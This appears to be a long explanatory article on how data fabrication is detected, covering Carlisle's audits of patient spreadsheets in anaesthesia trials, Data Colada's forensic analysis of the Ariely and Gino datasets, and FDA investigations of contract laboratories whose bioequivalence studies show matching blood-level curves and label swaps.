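Correlations between variables could explain many of the other extreme results. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the variables in each trial, the share of extreme results fell to 9.2 percent. That correlation is unrealistically strong for tables that mix variables such as age, height and laboratory results. Even under that assumption, 2.5 percent of the trials had groups so different that chance should produce such a difference only once in a thousand trials. Something had gone wrong in at least some of these trials, but the tables can't show whether the cause was typing errors, faulty randomisation or dishonesty by the researchers.

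### Reading the patients' rows

As an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle could ask researchers for individual patient data as well as the tables. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes his examination of 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He judged that 67 of these (44 percent) contained false data. He called 40 of the 153 "zombie" trials, meaning that he thought the journal would have had to retract them if their flaws had come to light after publication. He found false data in only six of the 373 trials without spreadsheets.

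He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out, and plotted each column in the order supplied to look for recurring sequences. He also counted final digits, recalculated the averages and tests in the manuscript, and read the same authors' earlier papers. One file contained repeated runs of numbers that he didn't notice until the fourth revision of the paper. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. In another file, with 536 rows and 91 columns, he found copied blocks of data only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight, after *Anaesthesia* had published the trial. Three spreadsheets from one group of authors included some of the same patients, but with different ages, heights or weights.

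Carlisle counted duplicated rows or columns, copied figures, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, so his definition covers honest mistakes as well as fabrication. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after the authors corrected what the editors believed were minor, unintentional errors. Mo and colleagues report that 26 percent of the 153 trials contained fabricated data, but this overstates the finding, because Carlisle also used the zombie label for authors he considered incompetent.

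Most of these problems would not have been visible in a summary table. A typical paper reports about five baseline variables, whereas half of the spreadsheets had more than 4,500 cells. Of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01, the level below which the *New England Journal of Medicine* investigates. Copying could explain this, since a block of duplicated patients can have ordinary averages. A trial that passes the baseline test may therefore still contain false data. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* criticises an earlier study of spine surgery trials for reassuring readers on the basis of such a test, and argues that only an investigation can establish whether fraud occurred.

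The contrast between 44 and 2 percent exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped to detect false data, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019 he asked for patient data only when a paper looked suspicious, which produced 16 spreadsheets. The journal then began to request them routinely from seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, India, Japan and Egypt. Comparing trials from the same country before and after the change is fairer. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 trials from mainland China before it and in 23 of 49 afterwards. The true rate of false data is unlikely to have risen fivefold that spring, so most of the increase probably came from being able to see the patient data. Suspicion of individual papers doesn't explain the high rate among the spreadsheets, since 59 of the 137 later ones (43 percent) contained false data.

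But Carlisle knew where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that he may have examined trials from some countries more closely than others. He had no fixed threshold for calling a trial a zombie, and he trusted authors less if they had submitted one before. He writes that the paper's most important problem is that "it records my opinion". Ioannidis (2020) notes in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* that there is no estimate of how often a second examiner would have agreed with him.

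Outside confirmation was also scarce. The journal had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to investigate, and few of these trials have anything comparable to the blood samples from the stroke study. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) returned to 209 of the same submissions in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, but they kept Carlisle's classification without checking it. The objection is stronger against some of his conclusions than others. Anyone with the file can see a copied block of patients, and Carlisle published his reasons for each trial. But whether someone meant to deceive and when a trial becomes worthless are matters of judgement. The 44 percent is therefore better evidence of how often an experienced examiner finds bad data than of how often researchers commit fraud.

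The true share could also be higher. Carlisle sometimes found false data only on a second or third reading, and Ioannidis thinks Carlisle caught the careless manipulators but missed more skilful ones. Ioannidis calls the 153 trials a biased sample, yet he applies the rates from the seven countries to all the trials registered there and estimates that almost 90,000 are false. This estimate assumes that trials in every branch of medicine resemble those sent to one anaesthesia journal, and the audit provides no evidence that they do.

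Bramley and colleagues found that all 35 of the worst trials in their sample were run at single centres. So were 203 of the 209 trials overall, which means that having a single centre hardly helps to identify a bad trial. However, central statistical monitoring works by comparing centres, so it would not have worked on these 35. The journal had the patients' data for all of them.

Patient data may be easier to obtain than editors fear, at least before they have decided whether to publish. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 trials in 2023 and 2024 and received it for 59. Checking the data took Carlisle about three hours per trial on average. After the request, and with no other prompting, authors reported errors in their own manuscripts for six trials, and another group withdrew its paper without sending any data.

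## Spreadsheet files that exposed altered data in behavioural research

A spreadsheet file can preserve fonts, user names, dates and traces of earlier row positions as well as numbers. On their blog, Data Colada, the business-school professors Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons have used such traces to examine studies by well-known researchers. Two of the studies come from a 2012 paper that reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom.

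### Mileages that real drivers would not report

In one of the paper's experiments, a US car insurer asked customers to write down the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Some customers signed a promise of honesty at the top of the form and others at the bottom. The researchers calculated miles driven by subtracting an earlier reading in the company's records from the new one. Across 13,488 policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10.3 percent) more than those who signed at the bottom.

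In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues reported that they couldn't replicate the paper's laboratory results. They also noticed that, as in the fruit-and-vegetable trial, the groups already differed before the experiment began. The two groups' earlier odometer readings, which customers had given long before they were assigned to a group, differed by about 15,000 miles on average. The researchers suggested that the randomisation had failed, and posted the data online. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found signs of fabrication, which they described with Data Colada in a 2021 post.

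Most drivers cover a moderate distance in a year and a few cover a very long one, but in this file all distances between 0 and 50,000 miles were about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 115 customers had driven less than 500 miles and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. Nobody had driven more than 50,000. A test comparing the distances with a uniform distribution gave a p-value of 0.84. This high p-value was suspicious because it meant the distances were consistent with the output of a random number generator.

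The time between the two readings varied from customer to customer, so the miles driven should not have had a sharp upper limit. The bloggers think it more likely that someone used Excel to add a random number of up to 50,000 to each earlier reading than that the company removed cars driven more than 50,000 miles between readings. The paper mentioned no such exclusion, which would have dropped a car driven 50,001 miles in three years but kept one driven 49,998 miles in a single year.

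The last digits support this. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. In the new readings, these endings were no more common than any others, as would be expected if thousands of customers had copied their odometers exactly. As in the T-shirt study, the evenly distributed last digits were the anomaly. The earlier readings in the same file served as the null model.

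Half of the earlier readings also appeared to be copies of the other half. In the column for the first car, 6,744 values were in Calibri font and 6,744 were in Cambria. Each of the 22 four-car customers in Calibri had a counterpart in Cambria whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. The bloggers ran a million simulations that split the readings for the fourth car to make the two halves as alike as possible, and none produced halves as similar as the real ones. Round numbers were common among the Calibri readings but not the Cambria ones. Someone had apparently doubled the sample by copying every row and adding a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading.

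This evidence does not identify the person responsible. Dan Ariely, the behavioural scientist who supervised the experiment, was the only author in contact with the insurer, and the file's properties name him as its creator. A version he emailed to his co-author Nina Mazar in February 2011 already contained both fonts and the same mileages. The bloggers concluded that the culprit was Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer. Ariely denies fabricating data. In a statement quoted by Big Think, he said the company had collected, merged and anonymised the data. The insurer, The Hartford, told the US radio network NPR in 2023 that it had supplied a smaller data set, and that someone had altered it and added invented data. If so, the changes were made after the data left the company, but that does not establish who made them. The journal has retracted the paper.

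### How Excel keeps the old order of the rows

The bloggers' post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) examined another experiment from the same paper. Francesca Gino, who later became a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the experiment's data. The 101 participants solved number puzzles for a dollar each, then reported their scores and travel costs on a mock tax form. Signing the form at the top instead of the bottom reduced the share who exaggerated their scores from 79 to 37 percent, and the average travel claim from $9.62 to $5.27.

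The posted spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but eight rows in the two signing groups looked wrong. Six were out of sequence, in an order no sort command could have produced, and the other two had the same participant number and demographic details. The bloggers picked out these rows by their position and numbering, not by their results, yet all eight were among the most extreme in their groups and supported the hypothesis.

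An Excel file is a compressed bundle of smaller files. One of them, calcChain, lists formula cells in the order Excel calculates them. This is initially the order in which someone entered the formulas, and a cell keeps its place in the list when a user moves it. If column C has a formula in each row and a user moves row 7 to row 12, the list will run C5, C6, C12, C8. Anyone who unzips the file can then see that row 12 used to be between rows 6 and 8.

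When Uri and colleagues looked up the six out-of-sequence rows, four of them had clear former positions in a different group:

| Participant number | Group in the posted file | Neighbours in the calculation order | Neighbours' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Signed at the bottom | 3 and 10 | Did not sign |
| 12 | Signed at the top | 8 and 13 | Signed at the bottom |
| 51 and 52 | One in each signing group | 50 and 53 | Did not sign |

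In each case the participant number fits the old position and not the new one. The other two rows are weaker evidence. One seems to have come from the group that did not sign, but its neighbour in the list is on another sheet. The other had moved within its own group, which could not have affected the result. The bloggers acknowledge that they can't explain every odd pattern in the list. calcChain gives only an order, unlike an audit trail, which shows drug inspectors who changed a record and when.

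*Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) describes a different experiment, in which the bloggers could estimate the effect of undoing the suspected changes. The 178 participants had a chance to cheat on a coin toss and then listed as many uses for a newspaper as they could. Those who cheated listed 8.3 uses on average and the others 6.5 (p < 0.0001), which suggested that dishonesty is associated with creativity.

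Gino had sent the bloggers this data set as a plain text file, which has no calculation order, but its row order was still informative. The rows were sorted by whether the participant had cheated and then by how many uses they had listed, except that 13 of the 43 cheaters were out of order. One of these had listed 13 uses but came between participants who had listed 4 and 5. If someone had changed the number after sorting the file, it must originally have been 4 or 5. Replacing all 13 numbers in this way made the difference between the groups statistically insignificant, with a p-value of 0.29 using the lower possible values and 0.18 using the higher ones.

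Lowering 13 high scores among the cheaters was bound to shrink the difference, so that result is weak evidence on its own. The bloggers therefore also compared the full distributions of scores in the two groups, which were very similar after the replacement. They then applied the same reductions to 13 randomly chosen cheaters, and repeated this a million times. The average fell by just as much, but the distributions almost never became as similar. This is good evidence that the bloggers had found the right cells, provided that cheaters and non-cheaters were equally creative.

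### What the earlier copies showed

The bloggers had sent Harvard a report on four of Gino's studies in 2021. Harvard hired a forensic firm, which compared the published data with earlier files from research assistants, the survey platform Qualtrics and Gino's own records. Gino later attached parts of the firm's findings to a lawsuit, and the bloggers summarise them in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023). In all four studies, the published data supported the hypothesis more strongly than the earlier data did.

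For the tax-form experiment, the firm matched 90 of the 101 published rows to the research assistant's file by participant number and group. The 11 unmatched rows included all eight participant numbers that the bloggers had flagged, which would happen by chance about once in a billion times. Participant 49 appeared twice in the published data but only once in the assistant's file, so someone had probably duplicated that row later. Participant 13 appeared twice in both files. The bloggers had not flagged that number because the two rows had different demographic details, and they had attributed the repeat to a typing error.

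But the order of the rows had exposed only a small part of the problem. The firm reported that someone had modified entries in 52 percent of the responses without apparent cause. Changing a number in its original row doesn't disturb the order, so the bloggers' method could not have detected such changes.

The firm's published findings on the coin-toss experiment include an earlier spreadsheet in which someone had highlighted some cells in grey. In the published version, those cells had changed from 0 to 1, which altered who counted as having reported a correct guess. Cheaters did significantly better on a second creativity test in the published data, but not in the earlier data. The firm's findings don't cover the newspaper task, so they can't confirm or refute the bloggers' 13 corrections.

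A 2020 study provides the most complete comparison of original and posted data, because its 599 participants had written short essays that made their rows easy to match. Participants also rated how morally impure a networking event made them feel. Before seeing the original data, the bloggers had guessed from odd clusters of identical ratings that someone had raised the lowest scores in one group and lowered high scores in another. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) uses Harvard's full report to check this guess. The impurity ratings of 104 participants differed between the two versions, and the reported effect existed only in the posted data. Ratings had gone up for 88 participants in the group expected to feel more impure, including 58 whose ratings changed from all 1s to all 2s, and down for 16 in the group expected to feel less impure.

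The bloggers knew where to look from patterns in the posted files, but they needed the earlier copies to know what the cells had originally contained. When investigators compare two copies, as they did with the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database, they still have to decide whether the differences are corrections or tampering. The direction of the changes helps, since honest corrections should not consistently favour the hypothesis.

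*Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) makes another such comparison, for a 2011 study of how many T-shirts teams could fold under different kinds of leader. One of Gino's co-authors had obtained a research assistant's file that was older than hers. The counts differed for 29 of the 159 participants who appeared in both files. The assistant said some counts might have been corrected before final entry. The bloggers consider such corrections too small and random to explain the differences, which they regard as evidence of fraud.

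### Gino's explanations and the lawsuits

Gino denies misconduct and has offered several other explanations. For the networking study, she suggested that a research assistant might have made honest mistakes while cleaning the data, or that the posted data could be genuine and someone with access to her Qualtrics account had altered the version stored there. Simmons, whom she was suing at the time, tested the second explanation against the words that participants had used to describe the event. One participant, who wrote that it made them feel "dirty", had ratings of all 7s, the highest score, in the Qualtrics data and all 1s in the posted data. Across the 104 altered rows, people who wrote more negative words gave higher impurity ratings in the Qualtrics version, as one would expect, and lower ones in the posted version. An intruder would therefore have had to replace ratings that contradicted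 participants' words with ratings that matched them.

Gino also suggested that Mazar had manipulated data for the 2012 paper. Mazar told The Harvard Crimson that this had "no basis in reality". *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert that gives a timeline for the tax-form experiment. The research assistant emailed Gino the data on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. By Sunday afternoon, less than 22 hours later, she had sent her co-authors results from a version with three extra participants and many changed values. Nine days later the assistant sent the data again, still without the changes. Simonsohn concludes that nobody else had time to make them.

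In October 2023 Gino said she had found a different file, which matched the published results and which Harvard should have used. Harvard alleges that she fabricated it. Its expert had copies of her work laptop from 2021 and 2024, and the file was only in the later one. The 2021 copy had a different file with the same name in the same folder. According to the date stored inside the disputed file, someone last saved it on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system listed the date as 17 July 2010. Saving an Excel file updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's date, so the operating system's date should never be the older one. The expert concluded that someone had changed that date by hand. The laptop's log also showed that someone had copied the file from a USB drive on the day it was last saved. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine, that she found it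 among materials from her old office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her backdated it.

Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers in August 2023. Federal judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims against the bloggers in 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her remaining claims without a trial, as Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. He found that Harvard had a substantial basis in evidence for its sanctions, but stressed that he had not decided whether Gino committed research misconduct.

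Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). She argues that he applied the wrong legal standard, and that only the allegation about the 2020 study fell within Harvard's six-year limit. For that study, she says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that its own forensic expert disagreed with. The court has not entered a final judgment and still has to rule on Harvard's counterclaim for defamation, which concerns the disputed file, and on whether to penalise Gino for allegedly destroying evidence.

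## Generic-drug studies with implausibly similar blood-level curves

Before a company can sell a generic drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug. According to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), this means the body absorbs the active ingredient from both at a similar rate and to a similar extent. Companies often hire a contract laboratory to run the study. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) lists six such laboratories, five of them in India, that FDA has publicly warned about since 2011. At several, FDA found nearly identical blood-level curves for different volunteers, although two people seldom absorb and eliminate a drug in exactly the same way.

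### From blood samples to a ratio

Most of these studies use a crossover design, in which every volunteer takes both products. In an ordinary example, Genis-Najera, Sañudo-Maury and Moquete compared a test and a reference tablet of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in 32 healthy people. They randomly assigned which tablet each person took first. Staff drew blood before each dose and at set times over the next 48 hours.

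The drug's concentration in the blood rises while the body absorbs the tablet and falls as the body eliminates the drug. Analysts summarise the curve of concentration over time with two numbers, the peak concentration and the area under the curve, which measures total exposure to the drug. For each volunteer, they divide each number for the test product by the corresponding number for the reference product. They average these test/reference ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

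According to Certara's *How to fix your biggest bioequivalence mistakes*, FDA considers two products bioequivalent if the 90 percent confidence intervals for both average ratios lie within 80 to 125 percent. The two limits are equally far from 100 percent on the logarithmic scale, because 1/0.80 is 1.25. The whole interval must fall within these limits, so a product with an average ratio of 115 percent can fail if the study is small or the volunteers' ratios vary a lot.

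### How to rescue a failing study

Suppose a generic tablet produces peaks 40 percent higher than the brand-name drug. The volunteers' ratios will cluster around 1.4 and the study will fail. *Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes how dishonest laboratories hide this. After finding the wrong ratio in the first volunteers' samples, they analyse the same blood again under other volunteers' numbers, with the test and reference labels switched. A volunteer with a ratio of 1.4 reappears as one with a ratio of 1/1.4, or 0.71, and the geometric mean of the two is 1. The laboratory can also dilute the test samples by 30 percent, which lowers a ratio of 1.4 to 0.98.

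This kind of manipulation can leave traces in the submitted data. The ratios may change direction partway through the study, and curves from early volunteers may reappear under later volunteer numbers.

A study by Panexcell Clinical Lab in Mumbai had a clear change of direction. When inspectors asked the firm to analyse the first and last 12 volunteers separately, each half failed, as FDA set out in a letter to the firm:

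| Volunteers | Ratio of peaks (%) | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 71.26 | 64.78–78.38 | Fail |
| 13–24 | 141.80 | 124.27–161.82 | Fail |
| All 24 | 100.52 | 86.88–116.31 | Pass |

The overall ratio is the logarithmic average of the two halves.

√(0.7126 × 1.4180) = 1.005

The ratio in the second half is also close to the inverse of the ratio in the first (1/0.7126 = 1.40), as it would be if someone had switched the labels. Judging by the confidence intervals, the chance of a difference this large between two random halves of a genuine study is less than one in a million. Doubling the number of volunteers should also have narrowed the confidence interval, but the interval for both halves together was wider than that for the first half alone. With the same scatter and no difference between the halves, it would have run from about 93 to 109 percent.

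Panexcell replied that people's responses to this drug are known to vary a lot. FDA answered that high variability should make a neat split between earlier and later volunteers less likely, because random scatter would mix high and low ratios throughout the study. FDA had also found suspicious trends or matching curves in eleven more of Panexcell's studies. At Synchron, another Indian laboratory, FDA found a similar split between volunteers 1–41 and 42–72.

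On a server at Semler Research in Bangalore, inspectors found a spreadsheet that looked like instructions for substituting blood samples. It paired each of volunteers 41 to 60 with an earlier volunteer whose samples had replaced theirs, such as volunteer 10 for volunteer 41. When FDA had the firm plot the blood-level curves, the two curves in each pair were almost identical. Semler argued that its routine repeat measurements would have exposed any substitution. But they would not expose tubes swapped before the first measurement, because the repeat would measure the same wrong blood.

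Semler sued FDA for $50 million in 2018, claiming that a rogue employee working with a competitor had planted the spreadsheet while colleagues were at lunch (Brennan, 2018, *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit*). But a planted spreadsheet could not have made the curves in the studies match. Consultants hired by Semler found no direct evidence of substitution, but they saw the same trends in the data and could not explain them physiologically. A court threw out the suit on legal grounds, holding that requiring new studies had not violated Semler's right to due process and that sovereign immunity protected the government from the claim for economic damage (Pink Sheet, *CRO Does Not Have Same Rights As Sponsor, Court Says*).

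### FDA's case against Synapse

FDA based its case against Synapse Labs, in Pune, mainly on the submitted data. In February 2024 FDA asked the firm to explain anomalies in five studies, and in June it rejected the explanations.

In one study, the ratios scattered normally for the first half of the volunteers and stayed at or near 1 for the second half. Both halves were healthy volunteers taking the same products, so the scatter should not have disappeared midway. A laboratory could get ratios near 1 by measuring the same product twice. *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) lists giving volunteers only the reference drug among known methods of cheating.

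In a second study, the curves for the test and reference products overlapped at every sampling time in some volunteers. FDA would not expect this in even one volunteer, because the body doesn't handle two doses in exactly the same way. Synapse offered no explanation. It reran the statistics in five ways, leaving out suspicious volunteers, splitting the study in two or restoring original values that it had replaced. The study passed in four of them, but in the split analysis one part failed on peak concentration. Synapse concluded that it had not needed to manipulate anything.

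This is a weak defence because someone who alters data partway through a study may not know whether it would have passed anyway, and may also reuse samples to save work. The calculation also assumes that the remaining volunteers' data are genuine, which was the point in dispute. FDA replied that the reruns did not explain how the overlap arose.

For a third study, FDA gave four examples of pairs of volunteers with matching curves. Synapse's own software picked out three of them. The firm disputed the fourth because the two volunteers' concentrations differed by 74 percent at the first sampling time with measurable drug and by 183 percent at the last. FDA called this misleading. The two readings at the last sampling time were 2.12 and 48.459 nanograms per millilitre, and the test can't reliably measure anything below 50.55. At 13 of the 15 timepoints with reliable readings, the two concentrations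 were within 20 percent of each other.

Laboratories accept differences of this size when they measure the same blood twice. In a typical study, they measure about 10 percent of the samples again and require at least 67 percent of the repeats to be within 20 percent of the original, as *Development and Validation of a Highly Sensitive LC–MS/MS Method* describes. The disputed pair agreed at 87 percent of the reliable timepoints, so samples from two supposedly different people would have passed a test meant for repeat measurements of the same samples. The 13 matches aren't independent, though, because all curves for a drug have roughly the same shape, and two people with similar peaks will tend to have similar concentrations at other times too.

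In the same study, Synapse had replaced valid results. When its routine repeat measurements gave very different concentrations for several volunteers, it measured the samples a third time, got results that confirmed the repeats, and used those in place of the originals. The study passed only with the new values.

Synapse blamed an error in processing the original samples and maintained that only the repeats were authentic. FDA found this implausible because the supposed error affected only the samples around the peak in some volunteers and, in one batch, affected one volunteer's samples but not another's. Analysts add a known amount of a similar compound, called an internal standard, to every sample to reveal processing errors, but its signal varied no more in the volunteers' samples than in the control samples.

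Two repeats that agree are normally good evidence that the first result was wrong, but they would also agree if someone had altered the tubes after the first measurement. FDA's main objection was that Synapse replaced the values without first investigating the cause of the discrepancy. FDA inspectors look for similar selective repeats in drug manufacturers' laboratories.

### An iron study that needed its fourth group

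Another Synapse study compared two iron products. The firm dosed the volunteers in four groups, four to six days apart. FDA calculated the average area under the curve for each group, after subtracting the iron already in the volunteers' blood:

| Group | Test product | Reference product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141,932 | 120,082 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 158,215 | 116,471 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 155,422 | 127,245 | 1.22 |
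| 4 | 125,924 | 151,754 | 0.83 |

With only the first three groups, the ratio was 1.25 and the upper confidence limit was 134.49 percent, well above the permitted 125. The study passed only when FDA included the fourth group. If the groups were equally large, the fourth would have brought the ratio down to about 1.13:

(1.18 × 1.36 × 1.22 × 0.83)^(1/4) ≈ 1.13

Someone could have produced this result by swapping the test and reference labels in group 4. In that group, the test product's average is close to the reference product's earlier averages, and vice versa. With the labels switched, the group's ratio would be 1.21, between those of groups 1 and 3. The group averages are consistent with a label swap but don't prove that one took place.

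Synapse argued that the pattern was not unusual because the groups differed in a similar way on every measure, including peak concentration. FDA analyzed the data and found a significant difference between groups in the area under the curve (p < 0.0001) but not in the peaks. Synapse had also written that results should be similar in every group if nobody had interfered with the analysis, and FDA agreed but pointed out that the results differed between groups.

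Schütz warns that groups can differ by chance and that a difference between them should not count as a sign of manipulation. A p-value below 0.0001 is hard to attribute to chance, even when a regulator checks hundreds of studies, but the difference could still have an innocent cause, such as a mix-up of labels during dosing. FDA therefore thought Synapse should have looked for the cause before combining the groups.

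The iron study also had pairs of volunteers with matching curves. Synapse argued that the concentrations in these pairs differed by as much as 600 percent. It had calculated the differences after subtracting each person's baseline, which can turn a small difference into a much larger one. For example, readings of 110 and 111 differ by less than 1 percent. If the baselines are 109 and 104, the corrected values are 1 and 7, a difference of 600 percent. When FDA used the uncorrected readings, Synapse's 600 percent difference shrank to 18 percent, and another of 400 percent shrank to 0.4 percent.

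Finally, Synapse said that its laboratory work on the study had run without interruption, leaving no opportunity to tamper with it. FDA replied that someone could have intervened at other stages, and that the firm had not supplied logs for all of them.

### Searching for trends and copies

Regulators use software to look for both kinds of trace. Fuglsang's Buster routines detect trends by recalculating the ratio and its confidence interval as each volunteer is added, so a study that is failing until its midpoint and then reverses its trend stands out on a graph. They can also apply a runs test, which counts the unbroken runs of values above or below average. If 12 of 24 volunteers are above average and 12 below, a random order produces 13 runs on average. If all the low values come before all the high ones, or the reverse, there are two runs, which would happen by chance about once in 1.35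 million orderings.

Real manipulation is rarely so tidy, and Schütz notes that the runs test often misses it. In *Bust the Buster*, a bioequivalence forum post, a contributor tried to reproduce the routines on a data set he had manipulated from volunteer 60 onwards. The trend in the test product's values was not statistically significant, and the ratios had begun to rise by chance before the manipulation.

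Fuglsang's SaToWIB routines search for copied curves by comparing every curve in a study with every other and ranking the pairs by similarity. A study with 72 volunteers and 144 curves has 10,296 pairs, so the most similar pair will look very close even if all the data are genuine. The number of matches is therefore important. In the training talk *Analytical Data Integrity*, FDA inspector Scheibner argues, with an invented example, that one matching pair could be a coincidence but 18 are hard to explain.

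FDA has its own program, DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny). In a passage quoted by Schütz, FDA acknowledges that there are no practical guidelines on how similar two people's curves can be and still count as valid. It has proposed using machine learning to fill this gap. Schütz expects an arms race, in which laboratories learn to manipulate data in ways the software doesn't detect.

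Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool*, suggest a way to set a threshold. They propose re-measuring all the samples behind some volunteers' curves, rather than the scattered samples re-measured in ordinary repeat checks. This gives pairs of curves known to come from the same blood. An analyst can then compare how closely these pairs match in that particular study with how closely pairs from different people match. With suitable measures of similarity, the pairs from the same blood matched more closely.

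This approach has the advantage that its null model comes from the study's own drug, volunteers and instruments. But Fuglsang and colleagues call it only a first step towards a formal test, which would require data from many more studies. The laboratory also does the repeat measurements itself, so a dishonest laboratory could perhaps make its true copies look closer than they are.

A comparison of this kind strengthened FDA's case against Raptim Research in Mumbai. The firm had tested how drugs pass through donated human skin, using 20 pieces from each donor. In two studies about a month apart, for different drug companies, pieces from supposedly different donors gave almost identical curves. FDA (2025) found eight donors in one study with matches in the other, and a similar pattern in a second pair of studies. With few exceptions, the concentrations in the matching curves differed by less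 than 20 percent, close enough to count as a successful repeat measurement under Raptim's own rules.

Raptim argued that well-controlled conditions can produce nearly identical curves. In that case, pieces of skin from one donor should have matched at least as well, but FDA found they varied widely. The articles Raptim cited compared averages over many pieces, which vary less than individual curves. An outside audit found no evidence in the records that the firm had reused samples, but FDA replied that it would not expect people who falsify data to document how they did it.

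### Testing the blood again

Laboratories keep leftover blood plasma frozen, so a regulator can sometimes repeat the measurements. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes how FDA did this for a study of rivaroxaban at a contract laboratory. FDA suspected that someone had substituted or manipulated samples from the later volunteers to save a failing study. Its investigators collected 2,392 plasma samples, and its own laboratory developed a method to measure the drug and reanalysed the samples.

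Comparing the two sets of results suggested that someone had altered the volume of plasma used in the original analysis, probably to lower the test/reference ratio of the peaks. The instrument responds to the amount of drug in the plasma the analyst prepares, and the calculation assumes a standard volume. If the analyst uses 70 percent of that volume, the reported concentration will be about 30 percent too low. The plasma left in the tube doesn't change, so a second laboratory that uses the full volume will find the true concentration.

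This is much stronger evidence than a trend in the ratios because it points to a physical step in the laboratory. But it is still an inference from the measurements, since nobody saw the analysts at work.

Retesting stored samples can't easily clear a laboratory. After FDA rejected data from Panexcell and Synchron in 2021, some drug companies offered to have another laboratory measure the stored blood. According to Tampal (2023), in *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors*, FDA refused because it couldn't be sure that the tubes were labeled correctly. If someone swapped the samples before the first analysis and left them that way, a retest would reproduce the false results, so a retest that agrees with the original results is less informative than one that disagrees.

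Ren describes a study with two groups of volunteers, dosed a week apart, in which the ratio of peaks was 2.86 in one group and 0.32 in the other. Curves from one group matched curves from the other, and inspectors found a notebook listing the matching pairs. FDA then looked at studies of the same drug at other sites and found no similar anomalies. Some products had also failed in larger studies elsewhere but passed in smaller ones at the suspect site, even though smaller studies are normally harder to pass.

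### Clean inspections and downgraded drugs

Synapse pointed out in its defence that several regulators, including FDA, had inspected it before without detecting false data. Semler had a similar record, since by its own account FDA had inspected one of its facilities six times. Inspectors had discussed the anomalies with Panexcell but had not cited them on the form they use to list violations. Tampal writes that past inspections give too little reassurance "when data are intentionally manipulated", because falsification may become apparent only when reviewers consider all the evidence together. Cui (2022), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality in Application Submissions*, likewise warns that a favourable inspection doesn't necessarily mean the data are reliable.

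Swapped samples are especially hard for an inspector to find because the computer accurately records a measurement of the wrong blood. *Questions about data manipulation*, another forum post, explains that the paperwork, instrument logs and plasma sample inventory can all be in order.

FDA rejected all studies from Synapse, Panexcell and Synchron, including those without visible anomalies. In earlier cases it had rejected only data from particular periods. For Raptim, it rejected all the laboratory tests that did not involve dosing people, such as the skin studies. Companies may well have to repeat some honest studies as a result. But a generic-drug company has to demonstrate bioequivalence, and FDA can decline to rely on a study without proving it false.

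FDA left the affected generics on the market but changed their rating to "BX", which means the data are insufficient to show equivalence and pharmacists should not automatically substitute them for the brand-name drug. After the Panexcell and Synchron cases, it changed the rating for between 100 and 200 applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. In the Synapse case, FDA asked companies to repeat the studies elsewhere within a year or withdraw their generics. FDA does not disclose which companies used which laboratory, so patients can look up a drug's rating but not the reason for it. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines recommended suspending most of the medicines that Synapse had tested for EU companies.

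FDA has not found new safety problems with the drugs in the Synapse case, and by early 2023 it had found no significant safety signals or shortages after the Panexcell and Synchron cases. These findings make large dangers less likely, but doctors and patients may not notice or report a drug that the body absorbs somewhat too well or too poorly. Tampal reports that companies withdrew a substantial number of the generics affected in 2021, some for business reasons and others because the products were not bioequivalent.

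## Audit trails in FDA inspections of drug-testing laboratories

Drug manufacturers test samples from each batch before selling it, and keep testing stored samples to check that the drug lasts until its expiry date. A failed test can mean discarding or recalling a batch. Analysts who want to avoid this can repeat the test or recalculate the result, and keep only the version that passes. They don't need to swap blood samples, as in the bioequivalence studies. Because the reported numbers come from real measurements, checks on digits or spread are unlikely to detect the manipulation. FDA inspectors look for the missing results in the audit trail, a log in which the laboratory's software automatically records who created, changed or deleted each piece of data, and when.

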